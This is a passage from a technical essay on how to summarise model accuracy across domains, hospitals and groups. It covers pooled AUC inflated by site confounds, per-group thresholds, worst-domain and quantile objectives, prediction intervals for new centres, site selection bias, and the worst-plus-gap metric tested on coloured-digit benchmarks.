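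The published figures also show where the AUC of 0.931 comes from. About three quarters of the sick–healthy pairs in the pooled test set combine patients from both hospitals. Ranking by hospital gets about 98% of these pairs right, and the AUCs imply that the network trained on both hospitals does too. The network's entire advantage over ranking by hospital comes from the remaining quarter, where both patients are from the same hospital and its AUC is about 0.79.

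The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so the extra data may have helped it detect pneumonia. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals of the three networks overlap.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether unequal disease rates cause the inflation. They assembled cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on pooled data but 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but none of the four networks trained on unequal cohorts did better in Indiana than the network trained on the balanced cohort.

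A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most other regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). An AUC calculated within one hospital may therefore still partly measure differences between departments.

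### Voices, gait and reasoning

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, extended the hospital-only calculation to any number of sources. They applied it to five collections of speech recordings, in which the share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52%. Knowing only which collection a speaker came from gave an AUC of 0.697. Only one of six classifiers that used the recordings had a higher pooled AUC. All six had AUCs below 0.5 on a collection left out of training.

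Part of that drop could come from the unfamiliar recordings rather than the disease rates. Polak and colleagues tested this by removing speakers until every collection had the same depression rate. For one classifier, this cut the difference between pooled and left-out AUC from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing about as many speakers without changing the rates left the difference at 0.209.

In an extreme case, a site has only sick or only healthy people. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) examined data on how 133 people walked, some of them with Parkinson's disease. One site recorded only patients, another only healthy controls, and a third recorded both. Predicting the disease from site alone gave an AUC of 0.955, higher than the 0.882 of a model that used 159 measurements of gait. Within the mixed site, the gait model's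 AUC was 0.668, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.477 to 0.836. That site had only 35 people, too few to show whether the model detects Parkinson's disease at all.

The domains can also be exam questions. Bulut re-examined the finding that a language model's internal activations after only four tokens of reasoning predict whether it will solve a mathematics problem. A simple classifier trained on these activations had an AUC of 0.849 over attempts at many problems, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. It had learned which problems were hard, but could not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same problem. Many such studies collect one attempt per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero and their pooled AUC contains no comparisons within a problem.

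### One threshold for every group

Calculating AUC separately for each group has the opposite weakness, because it can make a model look better than it will be in use. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a group's AUC stays the same if all its scores rise by the same amount. But a moderation system that removes every comment above a fixed score would then remove more of that group's harmless comments.

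*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports this in an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, tested on simple artificial sentences. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", the classifier separated toxic from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. But the AUC for harmless sentences containing the word against toxic sentences from the rest of the data was 0.43. The harmless sentence got the higher score more often than not, so no single threshold could work for both groups. In a later version of the classifier, this cross-group AUC was 0.91.

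CivilComments comes from a contest whose score included per-group AUCs. Koh and colleagues replaced that score with worst-group accuracy, partly because per-group AUC assumes that the classifier can use a separate threshold for each group.

The choice of threshold matters in the pneumonia data too. Zech and colleagues set a threshold that caught 95% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set, and the network trained on both hospitals then correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia. When they set a separate threshold for each hospital, again to catch 95% of its cases, the network cleared only 45% of the patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH. NIH contributed less than a tenth of the pneumonia cases, so the network could miss more than half of NIH's cases at a pooled threshold and still catch 95% overall.

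### When to calculate within domains first

Whether to pool domains depends on which examples people will compare when they use the model. If each hospital decides which of its own patients to treat, only comparisons within a hospital matter, so researchers should calculate AUC or correlation for each domain before averaging. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) recommends this for medical risk models.

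The pooled score is the right one to use when someone will rank examples from all domains in a single list. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) give the example of experts who check the worst automatic outlines of organs in scans from several sites, where part of their job is to find the sites with mostly bad outlines. On prostate scans, one of the paper's two methods for detecting bad outlines was clearly better in the pooled ranking, but the two were indistinguishable within sites. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both pooled and within-site scores.

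Researchers should compare a pooled score with a baseline that uses the domain alone, like Zech and colleagues' ranking by hospital. An aid agency that ranks all the places in a country needs to compare towns with villages, but it already knows which places are towns, so it should ask how much a poverty map adds to that knowledge. If one threshold will apply to everyone, researchers should also report accuracy at that threshold for each group.

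Calculating within domains also has drawbacks. A site with only sick or only healthy patients has no AUC, so it drops out of the average, as two of the three sites in the Parkinson's data would. The average also depends on the weights. Van Klaveren and colleagues predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients at 35 European centres, and measured performance with the concordance index, a version of AUC that accounts for survival times. The index was 0.80 when pooled over all patients. The average of the 35 centres' values was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when more precise estimates got more weight.

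They preferred a random-effects average, which allows for real differences between centres as well as chance. It gave a mean of 0.77 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new centre.

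## What each summary says about a domain not yet seen

Van Klaveren's prediction interval was for a centre that had supplied no data, whereas accuracy summaries describe only the domains in the test set. Anyone who applies a summary to other domains must assume something about how future data relate to the tested ones. Each summary is the right target under a different assumption.

| Summary | Assumption about future data | What the summary then estimates |
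|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy, suitably weighted | The tested domains, in known proportions | The share of future examples the model will get right |
| Macro average | New domains, drawn at random from the population that supplied the tested ones | The expected accuracy on a new domain |
| Tenth percentile | The same | The accuracy that about nine in ten new domains will reach |
| Worst domain | The tested domains, in any proportions | The lowest accuracy that any mix can produce |

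### Any mix of the tested domains

Suppose that future data come from the $D$ tested domains in unknown shares $q_d$, which are non-negative and add up to one. If accuracy within each domain stays the same, then

$$
\sum_d q_d\, a_d \;\ge\; \sum_d q_d \min_j a_j \;=\; \min_j a_j .
$$

The first step holds because every $a_d$ is at least as high as the lowest one, and the second because the shares add up to one. Pooled accuracy therefore can't fall below worst-domain accuracy, however the mix changes. The two are equal when all the data come from the worst domain, so no higher bound holds for every mix.

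Group DRO aims at the same worst case during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write its objective as a minimax problem. The developer chooses the model's parameters $\theta$, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the mix of training groups with the highest average loss:

$$
\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big] \;=\; \min_\theta \max_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].
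$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The two sides are equal because the opponent maximizes the loss by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

The guarantee applies to new examples from each group, and training accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond and dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by hair colour and gender. With standard settings, group DRO reached 100% on the training photographs of every group but only 41.1% on new photographs from the worst group, the same as ERM. Both methods had fitted almost every training photograph, which left group DRO nothing to improve. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, neither method could fit all the training photographs, and group DRO reached 86.7% on new photographs from the worst group, compared with 37.8% for ERM.

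A new domain is usually not a mix of the old ones, so the bound doesn't apply to it. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard artificial test that shows this. A classifier has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five, and each digit is red or green. Colour alone gives the right answer 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. Shape alone gives it 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only colour therefore has the better worst-domain accuracy, and it scores at least 80% on every mix of the two training domains. In the test domain, colour is right only 10% of the time, while shape is still right 75% of the time. Group DRO reached at most 29.0% there and ERM 27.9%.

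The ten-point gap between the two training domains was a sign that colour is unreliable. Some theorems bound the loss on a new domain by the worst loss on the known domains plus a term for such gaps.

### One more domain from the same population

More can be learned about a new domain if it is exchangeable with the tested ones, which means that every ordering of the $N+1$ accuracies is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population meet this condition. The new domain then has the same chance of taking any rank from lowest to highest. Ignoring ties,

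$$
\Pr\big(a_{N+1} < \min_{d\le N} a_d\big) = \frac{1}{N+1}, \qquad \Pr\big(a_{N+1} < a_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{N+1},
$$

where $a_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest accuracy among the tested domains. A new domain is worse than all those tested with a probability of about 17% after 5 domains and 4.5% after 21. The second formula gives the equivalent for a percentile. For the tenth percentile of 21 domains, $k$ is 3, so a new domain falls below it with a probability of 3/22, or 14%, rather than 10%.

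These probabilities are averages over possible test sets as well as new domains. They don't measure how poorly the model might do on a new domain, and a given test set may, by chance, contain only domains where the model does well. If a model fails at one hospital in ten, a random sample of five hospitals will miss every failure 59% of the time, and a sample of 21 will do so 11% of the time.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, extend the counting argument to models that are retrained. They train on $r$ of $n$ domains, test on each of the others, and pool the errors across every choice of training domains. The error on a new domain then has a probability of at least $\tau(n-r)/(n+1)$ of being no higher than the $\tau$-quantile of the pooled errors. For a model fixed in advance ($r=0$) and the highest error ($\tau=1$), this bound is $n/(n+1)$,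 which matches the result above.

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of people who had stated how much money they would accept in place of a lottery. When training and test data came from the same group, a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, usually predicted slightly better than cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people weigh risks. For new groups, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to that group. The 81% forecast interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest carried a greater risk of a large error on a new group.

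*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses similar counting to attach error margins to numerical predictions. One of its methods sets some domains aside, finds the margin that covers, say, 90% of the examples in each, and then takes a high quantile of those margins. The resulting margin covers at least 90% of the examples in a new domain with a chosen probability. A probability of 95% requires setting aside at least 19 domains, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of margins. The paper also shows that such a guarantee is impossible in general for each particular domain, as opposed to a randomly drawn one, although approximate versions exist.

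### Why worst-domain scores fall as benchmarks grow

Adding a domain to a benchmark can lower the minimum accuracy but never raise it. If the domains are exchangeable, a new domain added to $N$ existing ones lowers the minimum with probability $1/(N+1)$, so the expected minimum keeps falling as $N$ grows. For example, if accuracies in the population are spread evenly between $L$ and $U$, the expected minimum over $N$ domains is $L + (U-L)/(N+1)$.

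We can calculate the size of the effect for the wheat data by imagining smaller benchmarks drawn at random from its 21 sessions.

| Sessions in the benchmark | Expected macro average (%) | Expected worst session (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| 5 | 49.6 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 49.6 | 20.8 |
| 21 | 49.6 | 16.0 |

The model is the same in every row, so worst-domain scores from benchmarks with different numbers of domains are not comparable. CivilComments has 16 groups and FMoW has 5 regions, so CivilComments would tend to give the lower score even if accuracy varied equally in both. Splitting a domain into smaller ones can also lower the worst-domain score but cannot raise it, because the domain's accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its parts.

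Noise lowers the minimum further, because the lowest measured accuracy is often below that domain's true accuracy by chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in every domain, and a developer tests it on 5,000 examples in total. With five domains of 1,000 examples each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 78.5% on average. With 100 domains of 50 examples each, it will be about 65%.

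Measures of spread are biased in the opposite direction, upward. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows this for the gap, the variance and several others. When the variance across $K$ groups is calculated with a divisor of $K-1$, the expected excess is exactly the average squared standard error of the group accuracies, which researchers can estimate and subtract. In a test on census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

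### Between the average and the worst case

A developer who expects new domains from the same population may want most of them to go well without planning for the worst conceivable one. Eastwood and colleagues propose quantile risk minimisation for this purpose. Let $R^e(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ in domain $e$, and let $\mathbb{Q}$ be the population of domains. The objective is

$$
\min_f\; \min\big\{\, t : \Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha \,\big\}.
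$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, training minimises the loss that 90% of domains do not exceed, the counterpart of tenth-percentile accuracy. With $\alpha=0.5$ it minimises the median loss, and with $\alpha=1$ the worst-case loss over the whole population of domains.

Since $\mathbb{Q}$ is unknown, the EQRM algorithm estimates the distribution from the losses on the training domains. It replaces each loss with a small bell curve and adds the curves, so the estimated tail extends beyond the worst training loss. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM pushes the model towards equal losses in all domains, which on the coloured digits means ignoring colour. EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy in the test domain, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits.

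On the iWildCam photographs, Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean | Median camera | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
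| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$ had the lowest 90% quantile of loss across cameras, and with $\alpha=0.99$ it had the lowest worst-camera loss, as intended. Group DRO had a higher loss than ERM even on the worst new camera. IRM had a lower 90% quantile than ERM but a higher mean and a much higher worst-camera loss, so which of the two ranks better depends on the summary used.

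EQRM also had a lower mean loss than ERM, which is surprising because ERM minimises an average loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to represent the population, or that the WILDS test domains may be harder than randomly drawn domains would be. Either explanation would also weaken the case for reading $\alpha$ as a probability.

On a second dataset, which groups molecules by structure, ERM had a slightly lower mean loss than EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ (0.051 against 0.053) but more than twice the worst-domain loss (16.04 against 7.16). The gap in worst-domain loss comes from a tiny fraction of the 43,793 test domains, which average 3.6 molecules each. At the 99% quantile, ERM's loss was 0.49 and EQRM's was 0.46.

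Reading $\alpha$ as a probability requires many training domains. With only five, the estimated 90% quantile depends heavily on the width of the bell curves. Eastwood and colleagues say that with so few domains, $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the model is, but its meaning is less precise.

### The worst case at a given distance

Another approach needs no population of domains. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, calculate the highest average loss on any data within a distance $\rho$ of the training data. They use the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another, and they measure it between the network's internal features $z$. If $Q$ is the training distribution, then

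$$
\sup_{P:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(z_0,y_0)\sim Q}\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(z,y_0)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.
$$

The left side is a search over infinitely many distributions, which a computer can't carry out directly. On the right side, $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving a training example. The algorithm moves each example to the point where its loss minus the penalty is highest, then adjusts $\gamma$ until the average squared movement is $\rho^2$.

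Feature distances have no natural scale, so Mehra and colleagues define a distance of 1 as the distance produced by moving every training example to the nearest point that the model misclassifies. Certified accuracy is therefore zero at a distance of 1. At a distance of one half, it is at most 75%, because that distance allows a quarter of the total squared movement, which is enough to move the quarter of examples that are closest to a misclassified point.

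Real shifts are much less damaging than this. Mehra and colleagues tested several methods on photographs and artworks, some artificially corrupted, and one method's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% at a distance of 1.2. They take the wide range as evidence that a few test domains can't represent all the others. It also means that distance alone predicts accuracy poorly, and that the certificate guarantees nothing at distances where the model is still usually right.

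The distance also allows examples to move only to others with the same label. Data with a different proportion of each label are therefore infinitely far away, so no certificate covers a hospital with a different disease rate. To measure a new hospital's distance, the developer needs labelled data from it, and could use that data to measure accuracy there directly.

### A prediction interval for a new centre

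Clinical statisticians estimate how much performance varies between centres and use this to predict the result at the next one. In a random-effects model, the measured performance $\hat{C}_k$ at centre $k$ varies around a true value $C_k$, and the true values vary around a mean $\mu$:

$$
\hat{C}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(C_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad C_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \tau^2).
$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the chance error from having a limited number of patients, and $\tau^2$ is the real variance between centres. For $K$ centres, van Klaveren and colleagues give the 95% prediction interval for the true performance at a new one as

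$$
\hat\mu \;\pm\; t_{K-2}^{\,0.975}\,\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},
$$

where $t_{K-2}^{\,0.975}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's $t$-distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom. More patients or more centres make $\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)$ smaller, but $\tau$ stays the same size because it describes the centres themselves. In the brain-injury data, $\hat\tau$ was 0.085, and it accounts for nearly all of the interval from 0.60 to 0.95.

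The interval depends on the assumption that true performance follows a normal distribution. When van Klaveren and colleagues repeated the calculation on the log-odds scale, the interval was 0.58 to 0.89. A normal distribution fitted their data better on the original scale, but *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, a protocol for a study of pregnancy complications, uses the log-odds scale because results from a simulation study supported it.

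Counting ranks does not assume a normal distribution, but it gives weaker guarantees when there are few domains. If wheat sessions are exchangeable, the measured accuracy on a new one has a 91% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the 21 accuracies, 16.0% and 77.1%. The normal 95% prediction interval for that accuracy runs from about 14% to 86%. With five domains, the chance that a new accuracy falls between the lowest and highest would be only 67%. The normal formula could still produce a 95% interval, but five values are too few to check whether the normal distribution fits.

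### Sites are seldom random draws

Exchangeability depends on what counts as a domain. The 21 wheat sessions come from only five contributors, in Queensland, Kansas, Arizona, Mexico and Saskatchewan. For another session from one of these contributors, 4.5% may be a reasonable estimate of the chance that its accuracy is the lowest yet. For a new contributor, it is better to compare contributors' average accuracies, and the chance that the new average is the lowest yet is 17%. Similarly, the 44 groups that Andrews and colleagues studied came from 14 papers, with 30 groups from a single paper. Andrews and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with each paper as a domain.

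Selection is a harder problem because adding more sites of the same kind doesn't remove it. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) examined 111 randomised trials of an American programme that sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. He used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is a large error given that press reports put the programme's savings at around 2%. Utilities in environmentalist areas had been more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly.

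Allcott's trials measured a programme's effects, not a classifier's accuracy, but hospitals that take part in research are also unusual. He found that 1,722 of 4,653 US hospitals had hosted a drug trial. These hospitals were larger and more urban, with more advanced technology and lower death rates among heart attack and pneumonia patients. If a diagnostic model works better with newer equipment, tests at such hospitals will overstate its accuracy elsewhere.

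Data for medical AI are geographically concentrated too. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of US studies whose data could be located trained diagnostic models on patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* finds that 95.1% of patient groups in studies of such models came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none from low-income ones.

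Dataset selection can also bias scores downward. Koh and colleagues favoured datasets with large accuracy drops for WILDS, so its scores may underestimate accuracy on a typical new domain.

Andrews and colleagues calculate how much a limited amount of selection matters. Suppose that no kind of domain is more than $\Gamma$ times as common among future domains as among the tested ones, or less than $1/\Gamma$ times as common. Their bound implies that, for a fixed model,

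$$
\Pr(\text{the new domain is worse than all } N \text{ tested}) \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma^2}{N+\Gamma^2}.
$$

With $\Gamma=2$, the limit is 16% for 21 domains and 44% for five. If the test set could never have included a certain kind of site, such as a clinic in a low-income country, no finite $\Gamma$ applies, so the limit no longer holds.

A better remedy is to sample the sites at random. Eastwood and colleagues concede that hospitals are rarely independent, because they share funders and suppliers. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and then deploying the model nationwide. If 100 randomly chosen hospitals were instead held back for testing, the model would have about a 1% chance of being less accurate at the next randomly chosen hospital than at any of those 100.

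However, hospitals can refuse to take part. Allcott describes a study of job training in which researchers approached 200 sites and 16 agreed. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) discusses dividing the sites into similar groups, sampling at random within each group and replacing any site that declines with another from the same group. This reduces the bias from refusals but can't remove the bias caused by differences between willing and unwilling sites within a group.

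*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead proposes choosing sites deliberately, to limit the worst-case error under shifts that the researchers specify in advance. The method requires informative data about every candidate site before the study starts, and its guarantee covers only the specified shifts.

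## Controlled tests where the true worst case is known

An ordinary benchmark has no data from unseen domains, so nobody can use it to check what a summary implies about them. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, built datasets with 64 or 101 domains to make this check possible. They gave each training algorithm between 3 and 24 of the domains, then compared summaries of its errors on those domains with its error on the worst domain in the whole dataset.

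### Worst error plus a share of the gap

Hwang and colleagues took 14 algorithms from DomainBed, a software testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. For each algorithm, they left out one of the $N$ given domains, trained on the others and measured the error rate on the one left out. Repeating this for every domain gives $N$ errors, $r_1$ to $r_N$. Researchers usually report their mean. Hwang and colleagues propose

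$$
\text{worst-plus-gap} = \max_n r_n + \frac{\max_n r_n - \min_n r_n}{N-2} .
$$

Suppose one algorithm has errors of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 30% at five hospitals, and another has 20, 22, 24, 25 and 27%. The first has the lower mean error, at 17% compared with 23.6%, but the second has the lower worst-plus-gap, at $27 + 7/3 = 29.3\%$ compared with $30 + 20/3 = 36.7\%$.

The gap adds less to the worst error as the number of domains grows. On the 21 wheat sessions, the gap of 61.1 points would add only 3.2 points to the worst error of 84%.

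To get the true score, Hwang and colleagues trained each algorithm on all the given domains and took its highest error over the full set of 64 or 101. They calculated the rank correlation between each summary and the true score across the 14 algorithms. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

They include the gap because the worst error alone can favour a model that relies on a shortcut, as with Eastwood and colleagues' coloured digits. In their version, colour gives the right answer 90%, 85% and 80% of the time in three domains, so a colour-only model has a worst error of 20%, against 25% for a shape-only one. Adding the gap raises the colour model's score to 30% and leaves the shape model's at 25%. (The gap alone would favour random guessing, which is equally bad everywhere.)

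This repair depends on having only three domains. With four domains spread over the same range, the colour model would also score 25%, and with five it would score 23.3% and rank first again. Adding domains of the same kind improves the colour model's score under the formula, although none of them tests the model where colour is misleading.

### Where the formula comes from

Let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest errors of a fixed model over all domains. Hwang and colleagues prove two theorems that relate $b$ to the errors on $N$ given domains. One assumes that errors are independent draws from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta^2$,

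$$
b = \frac{N+1}{N}\max_n r_n + O\!\left(\frac{b-a}{N\delta}\right).
$$

The gap affects this result only through the remainder, which is of order $1/N$, like the correction to the worst error. The theorem therefore doesn't justify weighting the gap by $1/(N-2)$, or even adding it rather than subtracting it.

That weight comes from the other theorem, which assumes that the highest observed error is within $(b-a)/N$ of $b$ and the lowest within $(b-a)/N$ of $a$. The observed gap is then at least $(b-a)(N-2)/N$. Rearranging gives an upper limit on $b-a$, and substituting it into the first half of the assumption gives

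$$
b \;\le\; \max_n r_n + \frac{b-a}{N} \;\le\; \max_n r_n + \frac{\max_n r_n - \min_n r_n}{N-2} .
$$

The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumption, which places the observed worst case close to the true one from the start. Uniform draws often violate this assumption. With five domains, both halves of it hold only 42% of the time, and the final bound holds 68% of the time. To hold 95% of the time, the bound would have to add 1.1 times the gap instead of a third of it.

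The formula also divides by zero when there are two domains. Under the uniform assumption, dividing the gap by $N-1$ would give an unbiased estimate of $b$ and would also work for two domains.

Both theorems concern one fixed model, but the $N$ errors come from $N$ different models, each trained without one domain. To account for this difference, Hwang and colleagues assume that training on an additional domain never raises the worst-case error.

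### Coloured digits with 101 domains

Each domain in the main dataset is identified by a number $e$ between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, which is the probability that a fixed rule gives the right class from the colour. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape has a 25% error in every domain. A model that uses only colour is always wrong in one of the two extreme domains, where $e$ is 0 or 1.

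Most of the given domains have $e$ between 0.8 and 0.9, and a minority have $e$ between 0.1 and 0.2, where the colour rule misleads. Hwang and colleagues varied the total number of domains and the ratio of majority to minority domains. Each cell below gives two rank correlations with the true score, first for worst-plus-gap and then for the average, each a mean over three runs.

| Minority domains | Ratio 3:1 | Ratio 4:1 | Ratio 5:1 |
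|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 / 0.166 | 0.596 / 0.299 | 0.600 / −0.458 |
| 2 | 0.643 / 0.600 | 0.758 / 0.471 | 0.773 / 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.782 / 0.543 | 0.752 / 0.644 | 0.856 / 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.764 / 0.540 | 0.905 / 0.721 | 0.792 / 0.235 |

Worst-plus-gap has the higher correlation in all 12 settings. With five majority domains and one minority domain, the average has a correlation of −0.458, so algorithms with a better average tend to have a worse true score.

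A simplified calculation for those six domains shows why the average is so uninformative. Suppose one model always follows the colour rule and another uses only shape.

| Error (%) | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the six given domains | 27.5 | 25 |
| Worst-plus-gap | 110 | 25 |
| Worst of all 101 domains | 100 | 25 |

Five small errors almost cancel out the large one. With seven majority domains and one minority domain, the colour model would have the better average.

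Worst-plus-gap is less accurate when there is only one minority domain. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of domains, but leaving out one domain at a time probably contributes. When they leave out the only domain where colour misleads, no algorithm can learn from the other domains that colour is unreliable. Every algorithm may then do badly on the omitted domain, including those that would have ignored colour after training on all the domains.

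An earlier experiment with coloured digits fits this explanation. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) started with two domains where colour helped and one where it misled, and standard methods did very badly on the misleading one. Adding a third domain where colour helped made little difference, but adding a second where it misled brought worst-domain accuracy much closer to the median.

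### Choosing an algorithm

Developers usually need to find the best algorithm, not rank them all. Hwang and colleagues ran each of the 12 settings three times and report that worst-plus-gap identified the truly best algorithm in 25 of the 36 cases (their table of chosen algorithms gives 26), while the average identified it in 9. The algorithm chosen by worst-plus-gap had a true error almost as low as that of the best one. Choosing by the average raised the true error by as much as 70 points.

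The choice was easier than it appears from these figures. The truly best algorithm was always either group DRO or VREx, which penalises differences in loss between training domains. Worst-plus-gap always selected one of these two, and the average did so in half the cases. Group DRO was best in 28 of the 36 cases, so a developer who always chose it without measuring anything would have been right slightly more often than one who used worst-plus-gap.

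Hwang and colleagues also use the coloured digits to explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best specialised algorithms on average accuracy, although ERM is known to be vulnerable to distribution shift. On the coloured digits, ERM's true error was far higher than the best algorithm's, but their averages were almost equal. Their worst-plus-gap scores differed clearly.

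*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues instead that ERM does well because many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a learned shortcut harmful. If so, changing the summary metric would not expose ERM's weakness on those benchmarks. The two explanations are compatible, since averaging can hide a failure only if the test data contain one.

### Photographs

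Two further datasets pair photographs with an artificial shortcut. One has colour-tinted photographs of cats and dogs, and the other has photographs of ten kinds of object with a coloured line drawn on each image. Each dataset has 101 domains, of which five are given. On the cats and dogs, with four majority domains and one minority domain, the correlation with the true score was 0.641 for worst-plus-gap and −0.549 for the average. The algorithm chosen by worst-plus-gap had a true error 10.1 points higher than the best algorithm's, and the one chosen by the average had a true error 39.3 points higher. On the images with lines, the differences were only 2.1 and 3.0 points.

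When all five given domains came from the majority, worst-plus-gap's correlation fell to 0.253 on the cats and dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.397 over three runs, but rose to 0.808 on the images with lines. The average's correlation also rose on the images with lines, to 0.673.

The remaining datasets have no built-in shortcut. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Hwang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to each dataset's four sources. This makes 64 domains per dataset, including the clean originals. They then randomly chose one or two corrupted versions of each source as the given domains.

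Here the advantage of worst-plus-gap is small. Its correlation was higher than the average's in all 12 runs, but the median difference was only 0.046, and in one run the correlations were 0.617 for worst-plus-gap and 0.613 for the average. A rank correlation over 14 algorithms is noisy (its standard deviation is 0.28 for unrelated rankings), so a difference of this size in a single run means little. The consistent direction across runs suggests a slight real advantage.

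Omitting one of the four PACS sources from the given domains affected the mean correlation more than the choice of summary did. The correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.48 for worst-plus-gap and from 0.69 to 0.37 for the average.

### Worst alone, gap alone or both

Hwang and colleagues also tested the two parts of their measure separately on the datasets with shortcuts. The table adds the average for the same settings.

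| Rank correlation with the true score | Worst alone | Gap alone | Worst-plus-gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.749 | 0.694 | 0.720 | 0.372 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.556 | 0.662 | 0.641 | −0.549 |
| Images with lines | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.632 | 0.226 |

The best measure differs by dataset: the worst error on the digits, the gap on the cats and dogs, and the combination on the images with lines. Hwang and colleagues recommend the combination because it is never much worse than the best measure. Their recommendation is reasonable but rests on three datasets, two of which (the cats and dogs and the images with lines) have a single ratio of majority to minority domains.

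All three measures beat the average by a wide margin, so most of the improvement comes from using the extremes rather than from the exact formula. Hwang and colleagues did not test worst-plus-gap on domains with few examples, where the extremes are noisy.

### A target that favours the worst case

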